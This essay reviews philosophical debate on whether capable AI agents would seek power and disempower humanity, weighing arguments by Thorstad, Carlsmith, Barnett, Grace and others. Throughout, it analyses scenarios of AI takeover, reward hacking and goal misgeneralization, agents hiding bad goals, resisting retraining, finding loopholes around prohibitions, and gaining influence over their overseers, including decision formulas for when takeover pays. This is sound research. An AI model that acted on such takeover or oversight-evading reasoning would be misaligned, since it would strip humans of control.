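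*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that an intelligent agent would need several values. According to the paper, scenarios of instrumental convergence wrongly assume a single overriding goal that determines everything else the agent wants, whereas having many values helps an agent stay balanced and adaptable in an unpredictable world. This may be true, but having several values would not by itself protect us. An agent that valued decimals of pi, elegant proofs and large telescopes would want our resources for all three, and none of those values would give it a reason to spare us. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because some of his values concern other people.

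A defender of the argument can also make a weaker claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which covers a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and a single system could be enough if it were sufficiently capable. But the defender can't rely on convergence alone, and must also show that training has a serious chance of producing at least one capable system whose other values are too weak to restrain it.

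### How misaligned would the agent have to be?

Misalignment comes in degrees. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly overthrow humanity for that reason. Thorstad describes two much more serious faults that could support the last step:

- Catastrophic underweighting. The agent gives some kinds of human disempowerment far less negative value than it should.
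- Rapid swamping. The agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

We can illustrate both with the agent that calculates pi. Suppose its developers want it to count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000,000 units of utility. Suppose also that a takeover is certain to succeed and would gain the agent only extra decimals.

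| Agent | Loss it assigns to disempowering humanity | Value it assigns to the extra decimals | Does it take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly misaligned | 900,000 | 50 | No |
| Catastrophic underweighting | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Rapid swamping | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Yes |

The slightly misaligned agent assigns a loss that is off by a tenth, which doesn't change what it does. It would take over only if it assigned a loss below 50, one twenty-thousandth of the intended figure. The swamped agent assigns exactly the loss its developers intended, but it values decimals so highly that they outweigh this loss.

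Swamping can also get worse while the agent's goals stay the same, because it depends on how much the agent could achieve. If every extra quadrillion decimals is worth 1 unit to the agent, without limit, the agent is safe as long as a takeover would yield only 50 quadrillion. But if better technology raised the yield to ten million quadrillion, the same agent would prefer to take over. Capping the total value of decimals, for example at 1,000 units, would prevent this.

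Thorstad regards both faults as dramatic and asks why we should expect developers to build and deploy agents that have them. Defenders have a fairly good answer for underweighting. Developers could produce an error even larger than a drop from 1,000,000 to 10 just by failing to make an agent care about people, since that agent would assign a loss of 0. Omohundro's and Bostrom's imagined agents are like this. The dispute is therefore partly about whether training tends to leave out concern for people altogether or to instil an imperfect version of it. If it instils an imperfect version, the degree of imperfection matters a great deal, and the argument for catastrophe has to address it.

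### Three reasons to expect dangerous goals

One reason is reward mis-specification. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward a system for something that roughly tracks it but can differ from it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

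The real examples Thorstad cites are much smaller. In one, from 2017, an agent earned reward for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of part of the red brick. It turned the brick over instead of stacking it.

Thorstad replies that such mistakes are easy to understand when developers have to express a goal as a simple formula, but that we can't assume a superintelligent agent would need to receive its goals this way. Language models already understand a good deal about morality and about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone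 with tumours, it answered no and explained that the point was to save lives and end suffering.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and several generations of models have followed it, so the exchange is now mostly of historical interest. It was weak evidence even at the time. A system that intended to infect everyone would have had good reason to give the same answer, since, as Thorstad himself observes, telling us about such plans would not help it carry them out. The exchange also tested only whether the model could recognise a terrible plan, and a model could do that and still carry one out.

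Understanding doesn't remove the problem of mis-specified rewards either, because the reward shapes the model during training, before anyone gives the finished system an instruction. If human graders reward answers that look right to them, a model that understands the graders better may get better at producing answers that look right. Still, Thorstad's reply has some force against the older version of the worry, in which a machine had to receive its final goal before it understood anything about the world. If a model already has the concept of harm, developers can try to train it to avoid harm, which they could not do with the tomato agent.

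Goal misgeneralization is a second reason. The reward may be correct, but several goals would have earned it during training, and the system learns one that its developers did not intend. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue keys as well as open chests. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were abundant, learned to chop them down as fast as possible and caused deforestation in new surroundings.

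Both examples date from 2022 and involve very simple systems. Thorstad expects the range of such errors to shrink as systems become more capable and train in a wider variety of situations, much as it does in people. He points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. He also says no known case of misgeneralization comes close to the degree that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

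The best answer to this is that training can't include one important situation, a real opportunity to take over the world. An agent might learn the goal of leaving people in control, or the goal of leaving them in control only while they could stop it from doing otherwise. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in every ordinary training task, so adding more of those tasks would not show which one the agent had learned. Developers can stage fake opportunities, but a capable agent might recognise them as fake.

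This answer shows that broad training may fail to rule out a dangerous goal, but it doesn't show that training would favour one. The goal of leaving people in control is also simpler to state than the dangerous one. To find out which goal training tends to produce, we need evidence about actual systems, preferably from experiments in which they act rather than just say what they would do.

The third reason is that dangerous goals might be hard to detect. Researchers still struggle to read a system's goals from its internal workings, and a system with bad goals might have an incentive to hide them. Thorstad accepts that some faults will escape detection, but says that defenders still have to explain why these faults would be large enough to matter. He is right that the difficulty of detection is not by itself a reason to think dangerous goals exist, but it does mean that we should not be very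 reassured when developers look for them and find none.

### The car-parts objection

Even if most possible goals would lead a powerful agent to harm us, as is commonly argued, we can infer little from this about an agent whose developers selected strongly for harmless goals. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has compared the argument to reasoning that a car fresh from the factory probably won't start because most ways of arranging its parts would not produce a working car. That reasoning fails because the factory doesn't arrange the parts at random.

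The comparison supports Thorstad's objection to counting relabelled reward functions, but it does not show that AI developers will succeed. Car makers know fairly well what a working car does, and they can test a car and fix the design before they sell it. AI developers can also test behaviour, but they can't directly check the goal behind it.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that partly answers the objection. In 2023, they considered only goals compatible with an agent's training instead of all possible goals. They argued that an agent that learns such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Similarly, a factory that tests brakes only on flat roads may still produce cars that roll backwards down a mountain.

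But as Clark notes, this result comes from analysis, not an experiment. The analysis assumes that the agent ends up with some goal compatible with its training, and it covers the whole set of such goals. Garfinkel's objection applies again to this smaller set. Brakes that work on flat roads usually work on gentle hills too, because engineers chose a mechanism that doesn't depend on the road being flat. Similarly, training might favour some compatible goals over others, and harmless goals might be among those it favours. The number of dangerous goals that remain is a reason to investigate which goals training favours, but it doesn't determine the answer.

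### Short time horizons

Even an agent that doesn't care about people may have no use for a takeover if its goals are about the near future. If it has five minutes to fetch a cup of coffee, a plan that takes a year to work won't help.

Discounting has the same effect in a milder form. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 every month by doing its job. It could instead attempt a takeover, which would certainly succeed but would bring no reward for the first 12 months. If each month's delay halves the value of a reward, the takeover is worthwhile only if it brings more than 4,096 a month from then on. If each month's delay reduces the value by 1 per cent, the takeover is worthwhile if it brings more than about 1.13 a month.

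Businesses want AI systems that can complete long projects or run a company for a year, so we should expect developers to train agents that care about results some way ahead, but this is very different from caring about the whole future of the universe. An agent that wants good annual results has no direct interest in what happens after the year ends, and the usual arguments give little explanation of why training for yearly goals would produce goals with no time limit. How short an agent's horizon must be to keep people safe also depends on how quickly it could take over. If it could gain control in a week, a one-year horizon would not rule out a takeover.

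### Goals that a moderate amount of resources can satisfy

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin challenges an even earlier step, arguing that extreme amounts of resources do not even help with most goals once we ask what we are comparing them with. On a common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be under some baseline. Philosophers have had trouble finding one baseline that works in every case, and Sharadin concludes that we should always compare the action with a particular alternative.

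He gives the example of a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats people than if he eats poison. This gives us no reason to fear him unless those are his only two options.

Sharadin thinks the argument about resources has the same fault. The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources helps more than acquiring none, for almost any goal, is plausible but harmless, because agents will rarely face only those two options. It would be worrying if extreme amounts helped more than moderate ones for almost any goal, but he thinks this is false. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, he is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million.

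A million dollars might slightly improve the chances of getting the gum, since it could persuade a shopkeeper to reopen a shop that had just closed. But as with the endless checks on Bostrom's paperclips, this gives only a tiny reason to seek more money, and even a slight dislike of effort could outweigh it. Sharadin suspects that reasons of this kind are usually extremely weak.

An agent that dislikes effort could also cause trouble by writing a program that shares its goal but not its dislike of effort, and leaving the work to that program. Writing the program might take less effort than doing the extra checks itself, so a lazy agent isn't necessarily harmless. But this loophole exists only if effort is all the agent minds. An agent that also minds what its program would do to people would still have a reason not to delegate.

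Sharadin's examples also leave out the goals that people might most want powerful AI to pursue. Unlike the person with the gum, a system that has to make a company as profitable as possible, or prevent as many deaths as possible, can keep finding uses for more resources. He replies to a more general version of this point that nobody has given a reason to think a large share of a superintelligent agent's goals would require extreme resources. Commercial demand may be such a reason, but it depends on what developers choose to build and how they describe the task, so it can't support a claim about almost any goal.

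### Would the agent protect its goals?

An agent that is safe because its goals are modest or short-term might not stay safe if those goals changed. But Bostrom counted keeping one's goals among the convergent means, so the usual worry is that an agent with bad goals would resist retraining.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish taking suitable means to an end from choosing one's ends for good reasons, and say that the convergence thesis concerns only the choice of means. An agent that drops a goal does not neglect a necessary means to any goal it has. Suppose an agent wants decimals of pi until Friday, when it lets its developers retrain it to want clean rivers. From Friday onwards it no longer wants decimals, so it isn't failing to do anything its own goal requires.

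The obvious reply is that on Thursday the agent still wants decimals and can foresee that retraining will mean fewer of them. If it chooses actions by their expected effect on the number of decimals, it will try to prevent the retraining for the same reason it would try to prevent a power cut. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of the paper, one critic suspected that the dispute was only about words. In this critic's view, the agents we should fear are those whose desire for something incompatible with human values is as lasting as Gandhi's desire to avoid murder, whatever we call such a desire.

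Southan described the paper's target as narrow and found it plausible that people will build AI systems with self-preserving preferences anyway. If so, the paper removes one argument based on pure rationality but leaves open what training produces. An agent that judges future events by its present goals will usually have a reason to protect those goals, but an agent could be rational in the ordinary sense without judging events that way.

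### Prohibitions and the routes around them

Thorstad's refusal to rob the bank might work as a firm prohibition, ruling out the robbery before he compares gains and losses. A similar prohibition could stop an AI agent from taking over even when weighing the costs would not. The swamped agent in the table took over because 10,000,000 is more than 1,000,000. An agent with an effective prohibition on disempowering people would rule out the takeover without comparing those numbers.

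The standard counter is that a capable planner will find a strategy that the prohibition doesn't cover. An agent that may not lie could mislead people with carefully selected truths, and one that may not kill could build a successor that has no such rule. Researchers often call this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. The prohibition doesn't change the agent's goal, so the agent turns to the next best strategy, which may be nearly as harmful.

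How much this matters depends on the number of routes. Suppose the agent's prohibitions have a 90 per cent chance of ruling out each route to a takeover, independently of the others. The chance that at least one route remains open is 19 per cent with two routes and about 65 per cent with ten. The counterargument is therefore strongest when the prohibitions are narrow and the agent is so capable that it could take over in many ways.

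The argument that an agent will find loopholes in its prohibitions is weaker for less capable agents. If every realistic path to power involves breaking into computers, deceiving people or physically harming them, then a fairly crude aversion to those three things might block every path. The argument is also weaker if the agent objects to the outcome and not just to certain methods, because a planner has no reason to search for a loophole unless it wants what the loophole would allow. Someone who cares about a neighbour won't look for a legal way to cheat him, though someone who merely obeys a rule against theft may. However, developers can't simply add prohibitions until the agent is safe, because a system that refused to influence anyone or handle any resources would be of little use.

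Clark argues that caring about people's welfare doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by destroying humanity, but it may still regard people's power to overrule it as a threat to that goal. It could reduce the threat without hurting many people, for instance by making itself indispensable or gaining influence over the few who could intervene. Humanity would then be well looked after but no longer able to decide its own future.

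Clark points out that the people who can overrule the agent are only a small part of the population whose welfare it counts. Suppose 100 people out of 8 billion oversee an agent that simply adds up everyone's welfare. Even destroying all the welfare of those 100 would reduce the total by only about one part in 80 million, so the agent would gain by controlling them if it expected freedom from interference to improve the total by more than that.

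The conclusion holds only if the agent adds up welfare equally across people, the harm stays with the overseers, and the agent is confident that it has nothing to learn from being overruled. There must also be some action that reduces the overseers' power and whose benefits to the agent outweigh its drawbacks. Clark accepts that without knowing the sizes of these benefits and drawbacks, we can infer an incentive but can't predict what the agent will do. The condition about confidence may be the least likely to hold. An agent that expected its overseers to catch some of its mistakes would have a reason to keep them in charge, and having only 100 overseers would not weaken that reason.

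## Does the argument prove too much about people, companies and countries?

Thorstad, Gallow and Sharadin each look for a faulty step in the argument. A critic can also show that the argument is flawed without finding that step, by applying the same reasoning to agents whose behaviour we already know.

Suppose a headteacher argues that a school should ban phones because they distract pupils and a school should ban whatever distracts pupils. A parent points out that windows distract pupils too, so by the same reasoning the school should brick up its windows. That is absurd, so at least one premise must be false or incomplete. The headteacher could reasonably answer that phones distract pupils more than windows do and are less useful in a classroom, but this is a new premise and needs evidence. The parent has shown that the original argument for banning phones fails, but not that the school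 should allow them.

The objection works only if the argument's premises hold for people, companies or countries and its conclusion is false for them. Replies in the debate about AI dispute one of these two claims.

### Barnett's large countries

The researcher Matthew Barnett made the objection in July 2024, in a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He argued that we already live among powerful agents that don't fully share our values. If such agents had a convergent reason to take over the world from us by violence, he said, we would have seen far more violent takeover attempts than we have. His own values differ at least slightly from almost everyone else's, because he cares especially about his own interests and holds unusual moral views, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him in any way he can recognise.

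Three months earlier, he had used large countries as his example in the comments on Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), a forum post introducing Leonard Dung's paper of the same name. The paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One of its premises is that a misaligned AI capable of disempowering humanity will try to, because doing so would serve a large range of misaligned goals.

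We can apply this reasoning to a large country. Its goals differ from those of other countries, which can obstruct or even destroy it. More land, energy and money would help it achieve almost any of its goals. Controlling the world would therefore give it more resources and remove its rivals, just as it would for the agent that calculates pi. But large countries rarely attempt this, although some have conquered a great deal of territory.

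How much this counts against the AI argument depends on how likely takeover attempts would be if the argument were right. Suppose it implied that every great power had a 50 per cent chance of attempting world domination within a century, independently of the others. If we watched 20 great powers for a century and saw no attempts, we could reject the argument, because the chance of that would be about one in a million. If it implied only a 5 per cent chance, we would see no attempts about 36 per cent of the time, so we could conclude very little from seeing none. Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that powerful agents attempt takeover by default than against the claim that they occasionally do. The weaker claim could still be worrying if a single success would be permanent.

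### Grace's corporations

Katja Grace made a more detailed version of the objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for the research project AI Impacts. She set out the usual case for existential risk from AI in three steps, then rewrote it with corporations in place of AI systems.

| Step | The argument about AI | The argument about corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, partly because such systems are economically valuable. | Corporations will probably be goal-directed, partly for the same reason. |
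| Conflict | The outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe. We don't know how to specify human goals, and most other goals give an agent a reason to control everything. | The outcomes corporations want will probably be just as bad, for the same reasons. |
| Control | They could take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power, because they are far more intelligent than people. | Corporations could do the same, because they too have far greater intelligence than individual people. |

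The second step hardly needs rewriting. In the original argument, Grace illustrates a goal that is useful for a while and then disastrous with an AI that wants only to maximise a company's revenue.

The conclusion about corporations seems false. As Grace says, the argument points to real problems with them, but people do not generally consider these problems a threat to humanity's existence. Corporations seek power, and we only vaguely understand their goals, which don't match our own. But their goals overlap with ours enough that many people are glad corporations exist, and other human organisations can more or less control them.

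She admits that a couple of pieces of the argument don't apply to corporations, but thinks they are not essential. The most obvious is the claim that machine learning tends to produce goals other than those a system was trained on. This difference may matter more than she allows. The owners of a company can read its accounts and replace its directors, whereas developers can't yet read an AI system's goals reliably. But a defender of the argument who relies on this difference is no longer arguing only from the usefulness of power.

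*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that she chose the wrong comparison, because the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. In the comments, the author imagines a sister Earth with no organisations larger than families, whose people ask us whether large ones would be dangerous. The author says we would mislead them if we told them about corporations and left out governments.

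Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster to many people. None has ever ruled everyone, and none seems able to last forever. The author thinks technological and economic change could plausibly, though not probably, end both patterns, and concludes that it is unclear whether governments' record supports or undermines the AI argument.

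This weakens Grace's objection, which works only if we know that the conclusion is false for organisations. No organisation has taken permanent control of humanity so far. That counts against the claim that powerful organisations do so quickly, but her third step also allows for a gradual loss of control, which might take longer than modern states and companies have existed.

Grace also argues that taking over the universe would be too expensive and difficult to be worth considering for almost any human goal. She wants some good romance, for example, and thinks taking over would help if it required no money or effort. Like Thorstad's bank robbery, this is a case of Goal Realization without Goal Pursuit, but the expense and difficulty hold her back rather than her other values. She accepts that taking over is probably easier for an AI system than for her. Whether it is so much easier that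 a laughable plan becomes the best one available is, in her view, an empirical question about quantities. She imagines that if it isn't, AI systems might try to maximise Amazon's market share more or less legally. People would buy incredible amounts from Amazon and perhaps worry that it was too much, but murdering everyone would never be the best way to sell more.

### Do companies and countries lack the ability?

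Defenders of the argument can reply that companies and countries don't try to take over the world because they would fail. No company could defeat the armies of the countries it operates in, and no country could be confident of defeating all the others together. By contrast, the agent in the usual argument has a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom already allowed for this difference by making an exception for agents with comparable rivals.

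Barnett anticipated the reply, observing that we can easily pick out groups of people who together control more than 99 per cent of the world's wealth and resources, and who could take over if they united and decided to. One such group is everyone not born on 29 February. These groups don't take over, largely because they aren't coordinated, and Barnett thinks the same could be true of AI systems.

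This doesn't quite answer the reply. People not born on 29 February have no common goal, so they are not an example of an agent that could take over and chooses not to. But the example shows that we can predict little about what many AI systems will do by adding up their power. A defender who expects a group of AI systems to take over must also explain why they would act together, and why the sides would be AI systems and people rather than some other groups.

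Another problem with the reply is that lack of ability may explain why nobody has taken over the world, but not why strong agents so often leave weaker ones alone. If resources help with almost any goal and other agents are potential threats, a strong agent should dispossess any weaker one it can easily overpower. Most governments could seize Barnett's house with little effort, and many countries have neighbours they could defeat. They sometimes do such things, but much less often than this reasoning implies.

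Defenders who rely on ability must also show that AI systems will have it. A commenter on Dung's paper, titotal, complained that the paper skipped this step, since an AI can be very capable without being certain to conquer all of humanity.

### Do people seek power when it is cheap?

Another reply, from Carlsmith's 2021 report, is that almost everyone seeks power in some circumstances, especially when they can get it and keep it without giving up much. He accepted that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but pointed out that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

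Suppose that starting a company would take someone ten years of hard work and give her a one-in-10,000 chance of making a billion dollars. The expected return is 100,000 dollars, or 10,000 a year, which is worse than most jobs in a rich country. She could turn this down and still gladly take a billion dollars if she only had to walk for a minute to get it, without valuing money any differently. Her refusal to start the company is therefore almost no evidence of what she would do when the money is easy to get. Gallow, a critic of the argument, agrees that such a refusal can make sense. In a passage that a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's 2024 essay, he says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

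The reply weakens the objection. If large countries refrain from conquest only because they would lose too much by it, their restraint is poor evidence about an agent that could conquer with little loss. However, crossing the street for a cheque doesn't hurt anyone. If the cheque were the life savings of everyone in the next town, many people would leave it, and some would try to return it. The example therefore supports Goal Pursuit, at least for power that is easy to get and harms no one, much better than it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Carlsmith adds that human power-seeking seems to him quite dangerous when ethics, constraints and incentives don't check it, and dangerous enough even when they do. But people usually face such checks, so we can't infer from the example how an agent without them would behave.

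### Do the people inside an organisation restrain it?

Companies and countries consist of people, and this could restrain them in two ways. First, a company that wanted to overthrow a government would need the help of many employees, and any of them could refuse or go to the police. Second, people bring their own values, so a plan that would kill millions may never be put to the board. An AI system might contain nobody who could refuse, and it might lack such values.

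This restraint is incomplete, since people working for governments also built the nuclear arsenals. Barnett doubts that shared values explain much of the peace between large groups. He says that people are at best partly aligned with strangers, and that AI systems could easily be partly aligned with people too, because developers train them on human data. On his reading of social science, powerful groups mostly avoid war because they would lose a lot by fighting.

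Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought that shared values must contribute something to peace, given how often people have gone to war even with them. Barnett replied that people presumably also had empathy in 1500, when war was more common, so empathy can't explain why the present is more peaceful. He is right that it can't explain the change, but Dai's point was that there would have been more wars in both periods without empathy. Something that has hardly changed since 1500 could still have prevented wars throughout. Historical evidence can't easily settle this, because no country has consisted of people without empathy.

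Barnett tries to avoid the difficulty by using imaginary cases. He asks people whether genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, would disempower ordinary humans once they became much more capable. Most expect trade and compromise, but defenders of the AI argument reply that this is because such beings would share human values. The cases help show which premise someone relies on, but they can't refute the argument, as the example of the large countries might, because nobody has observed how such beings behave.

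Grace can accept that companies differ from AI systems. She considers the suggestions that people can rein companies in, that companies are not intelligent enough, and that they don't pursue their goals coherently enough. She replies that if any of these explains why companies haven't destroyed the world, the original argument has to include it as a premise, so that the argument applies to AI systems and not to companies. The defender must then support that premise. For example, "AI systems will have differing goals and power will be useful to them" would have to become something like "AI systems will have differing goals, power will be useful to them, and nobody inside or outside them will be able to hold them back."

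### Does a takeover have to be violent?

The discussion under Barnett's July comment was mostly about what his objection covered. One commenter pointed out that Carlsmith had written about takeover in general and that Barnett had added the word "violent". The commenter also thought Barnett was really disputing Carlsmith's premise that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily.

Barnett denied this. He said a takeover could be possible and easy without being rational, since an AI might work out that it would end up one paperclip worse off. He had specified violent or unlawful takeovers because he thought that was what most people meant by "takeover". He conceded that his comment didn't address a lawful and peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand control to AI systems over time.

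His opponent replied with two deliberately extreme examples. In one, AI systems invent an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy. In the other, they bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with self-replicating factories and boil the oceans, killing everyone except the people they bribed. Barnett said that propaganda is hard to reliably tell from honest persuasion, and that he would count boiling the oceans as both violent and unlawful. His opponent then replaced the bribes with legal lobbying and pointed out that people don't call coal companies violent, even though their pollution contributes to floods.

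The commenter was right that Barnett's definition is too narrow. A takeover needs only to be deliberate and against humanity's will, and an AI system could take over without breaking a law or using violence. If the deaths were only a side effect of the factories, the factories might not be part of a takeover, but they would still disempower humanity.

The objection is also harder to make about lawful power-seeking, because powerful organisations often do it. Companies routinely lobby for rules that suit them, sometimes at other people's expense. Grace's version still has some force, since this lobbying has not yet left humanity unable to decide its own future. But a defender of the argument may expect AI systems to gain power as companies do, only faster and with fewer checks, and history doesn't show that to be unlikely.

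Barnett's concession also covers a future he considers likely. In April he had complained that Dung's idea of disempowerment didn't distinguish between people living well on less than 1 per cent of the world's income and people being permanently poor and oppressed. He thought the first outcome was acceptable and more or less what we should expect by default. Dung replied that he considered both outcomes significant but had mainly meant permanent oppression or extinction. Living well on such a small share would still be disempowerment if people could no longer change the arrangement.

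### Which version survives?

The objection refutes the claim that powerful agents will generally attempt a violent takeover whenever their goals differ from those of other agents. Careful defenders such as Bostrom don't claim this, and Barnett said that the statement he was answering was hypothetical. But the argument reduces to this claim if its only premises are that agents' goals differ and that power is useful.

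Dung's reply to Barnett contains a version of the argument that avoids this objection. Suppose a single human agent, or a fully coordinated group, were powerful enough to take control and cared nothing for other people's freedom or welfare. Dung finds it plausible that even this human agent would try to take control, often with terrible results. If either the coordination or the indifference is incomplete, he says, the agent's behaviour becomes hard to predict.

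None of the comparison cases meets all of these conditions, so none is a counterexample to a claim about agents that do. Large countries lack the power to take over the world, the people not born on 29 February lack the coordination, and most individuals lack both the power and the indifference.

But the claim could still be false, because an agent that met every condition might, like Barnett's AI, expect takeover to leave it one paperclip worse off. A valid argument also needs the premise that the agent would do better by taking over than by doing anything else. Carlsmith explains that defenders have usually avoided arguing for this premise at length by assuming that the AI could take over very easily, in many different ways and with almost no risk of failure, so that even a slight gain would be enough. He finds the situation extremely scary if that assumption is correct, though he notes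 that the AI might still prefer its peaceful options for other reasons. If takeover is even somewhat harder, we need to know how much the AI would gain from success and how bad failure would be for it. Carlsmith said in the comments that he knows of no very clean argument that these weaker AI systems will seek power in harmful ways, only a list of challenges that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier.

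## When does taking over beat trade and compromise?

Carlsmith wrote *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* because he thought discussions of takeover, including his own 2021 report, had paid too little attention to what else an AI might want and what it might lose by trying to take over. His framework covers what the agent must be able to do, what its goals must be like, and how its options compare. It assumes that an agent attempts a takeover only if it expects to do better that way, and that the agent judges its chances fairly accurately.

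### What the agent has to be like

The agent must be able to search for plans, compare them and carry one out, and it must in fact be acting on a plan. A language model might be capable of planning and still answer a particular question without planning. The agent also has to stick to its plan, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day. An agent that began a takeover on Monday and worked towards something incompatible on Tuesday would probably fail.

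The AI must also think of taking over. Carlsmith points out that someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it. She loses nothing by overlooking this plan, because she would reject it immediately. But a guiltless sociopath who never thinks of robbing his elderly neighbour misses a plan he would have liked. We can't count on a highly capable planner to keep overlooking plans it would like. One commenter suggested that developers could consistently give low reward, during training, to systems that consider or pursue undesirable kinds of power. Even a superhuman planner might then leave such plans out of its search. This might work, but developers can only penalise the thoughts they can detect.

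At least one of the agent's goals must also concern what happens in the world, and that goal must extend far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and for the power to be useful afterwards. The goal doesn't have to be a final one. For example, an AI's only final goal might be to act as some ideal judge would approve. If the judge would approve of the AI curing a disease, the AI has a use for whatever helps cure it.

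Carlsmith expects commercial demand to produce agents that meet most of these conditions, though he is less sure about the time horizon. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), which restates the framework, he adds that an agent could acquire a very long horizon by accident. For example, developers might train it to be harmless, and it might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

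### Five factors in the decision

An agent that meets all these conditions could still have good reason not to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith compares the agent's best plan for taking over with its best peaceful alternative, judged by how well the agent expects each to serve its goals. His example is an employee tempted to hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to move abroad and live under a false identity.

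| Factor | For an AI agent | For the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | How much it values the position it would be in after a successful takeover | How much she wants 10 million dollars as a fugitive |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | How much she minds lying and stealing |
| Chance of success | Its own estimate | About 50 per cent |
| Aversion to failure | How bad a failed attempt would be for it | How much she fears that the police will catch her |
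| Best peaceful alternative | How well it could do without attempting takeover | How satisfied she is with her job and salary |

An agent's ambition has to be for a takeover it could actually achieve. Carlsmith says you might like to be handed a peaceful and flourishing kingdom, but if you could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, you would be getting a wasteland. An agent that needed help from other AI systems with different goals would also have to share what it won.

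Inhibitions can be more or less secure. Some people are afraid of spiders and would gladly lose the fear, while others are honest and want to stay that way. An AI might similarly remove an inhibition it didn't endorse if it could. If it didn't endorse its aversion to deceiving people, that aversion would protect us only until the AI could remove it.

### The choice as an inequality

Carlsmith presents the factors in a diagram and gives no formula. He also doesn't assume that an agent's feelings about the result and about the means combine in any simple way. But a simplified version that treats each factor as a number makes it easier to see how they interact. Let T be the value of a successful takeover to the agent, F the value of a failed one, B the value of the best peaceful alternative, C the cost of the means and p the chance of success. The agent pays C whether it succeeds or fails. An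 attempt then has an expected utility of pT + (1 − p)F − C. As long as T is greater than F, this exceeds B when

p > (B + C − F)/(T − F)

Suppose the employee values success at 70, her present life at 40 and failure at 0, and subtracts 5 (C) for the lying and stealing. She needs a chance of success above 45/70, or about 64 per cent, so an even chance isn't enough. If careless security raised her chance to 90 per cent, she would steal the money. But if she minded stealing so much that C was 30, she would gain nothing by it even if she were certain to succeed.

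The next three cases all set T at 100 and F at 0.

| Agent | B | C | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal grows with its resources | 1 | 0 | More than 1% |
| Its goal is nearly satisfied early | 90 | 0 | More than 90% |
| Its goal is nearly satisfied, and the attempt has a small cost | 98 | 3 | No attempt pays, even at p = 1 |

In the last case, an attempt that was certain to succeed would be worth 100 − 3 = 97 to the agent, which is less than the 98 it could have peacefully. Because takeover would gain it only 2 before subtracting the loss of 3, that loss is enough to deter the agent even if it doesn't love humanity or have a strong moral objection to takeover.

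### How quickly does the agent have enough?

Suppose the first two agents can each get 1 per cent of all available resources without a fight. The agent that calculates pi values resources in proportion to the decimals they produce, so if everything is worth 100 to it, 1 per cent is worth 1. The other agent gains 5 units of value from every tenfold increase in its resources. If everything is also worth 100 to this agent, 10 per cent is worth 95 and 1 per cent is worth 90.

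The second agent has what economists call diminishing returns to resources, because each additional amount is worth less to it than the one before. This makes it averse to gambling with them. It would refuse to exchange its 1 per cent for an even chance of everything or nothing, because it would be giving up a utility of 90 for an expected utility of 50. The agent that calculates pi would accept, because it would be giving up 1 for an expected 50. Both agents maximise expected utility, so we can't predict their choices from rationality alone.

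In the discussion under Carlsmith's framework, Barnett argues that compromise and trade will usually look better than war, and his argument relies partly on risk aversion. That assumption is reasonable for most people, who spend their first dollars on food and shelter and later ones on things they need less. It is less clear why an AI would be risk-averse. An agent trained to make as much profit as possible might value its billionth dollar as much as its first. Some goals would even make an agent prefer to gamble. If an agent wanted to ensure that nobody ever built a rival to it, controlling 1 per cent of the world would be worth almost nothing to it compared with controlling everything.

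The amount an agent could gain also matters. If a takeover would give it the resources of many galaxies, a peaceful share might be closer to a billionth than a hundredth. The agent with diminishing returns would value a billionth at 55, so it would attempt a takeover if its chance of success was above 55 per cent. The agent that calculates pi would attempt one if its chance was above one in a billion. Diminishing returns therefore make an agent much safer, but they don't guarantee that it will accept a small share.

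### When does failure deter an agent?

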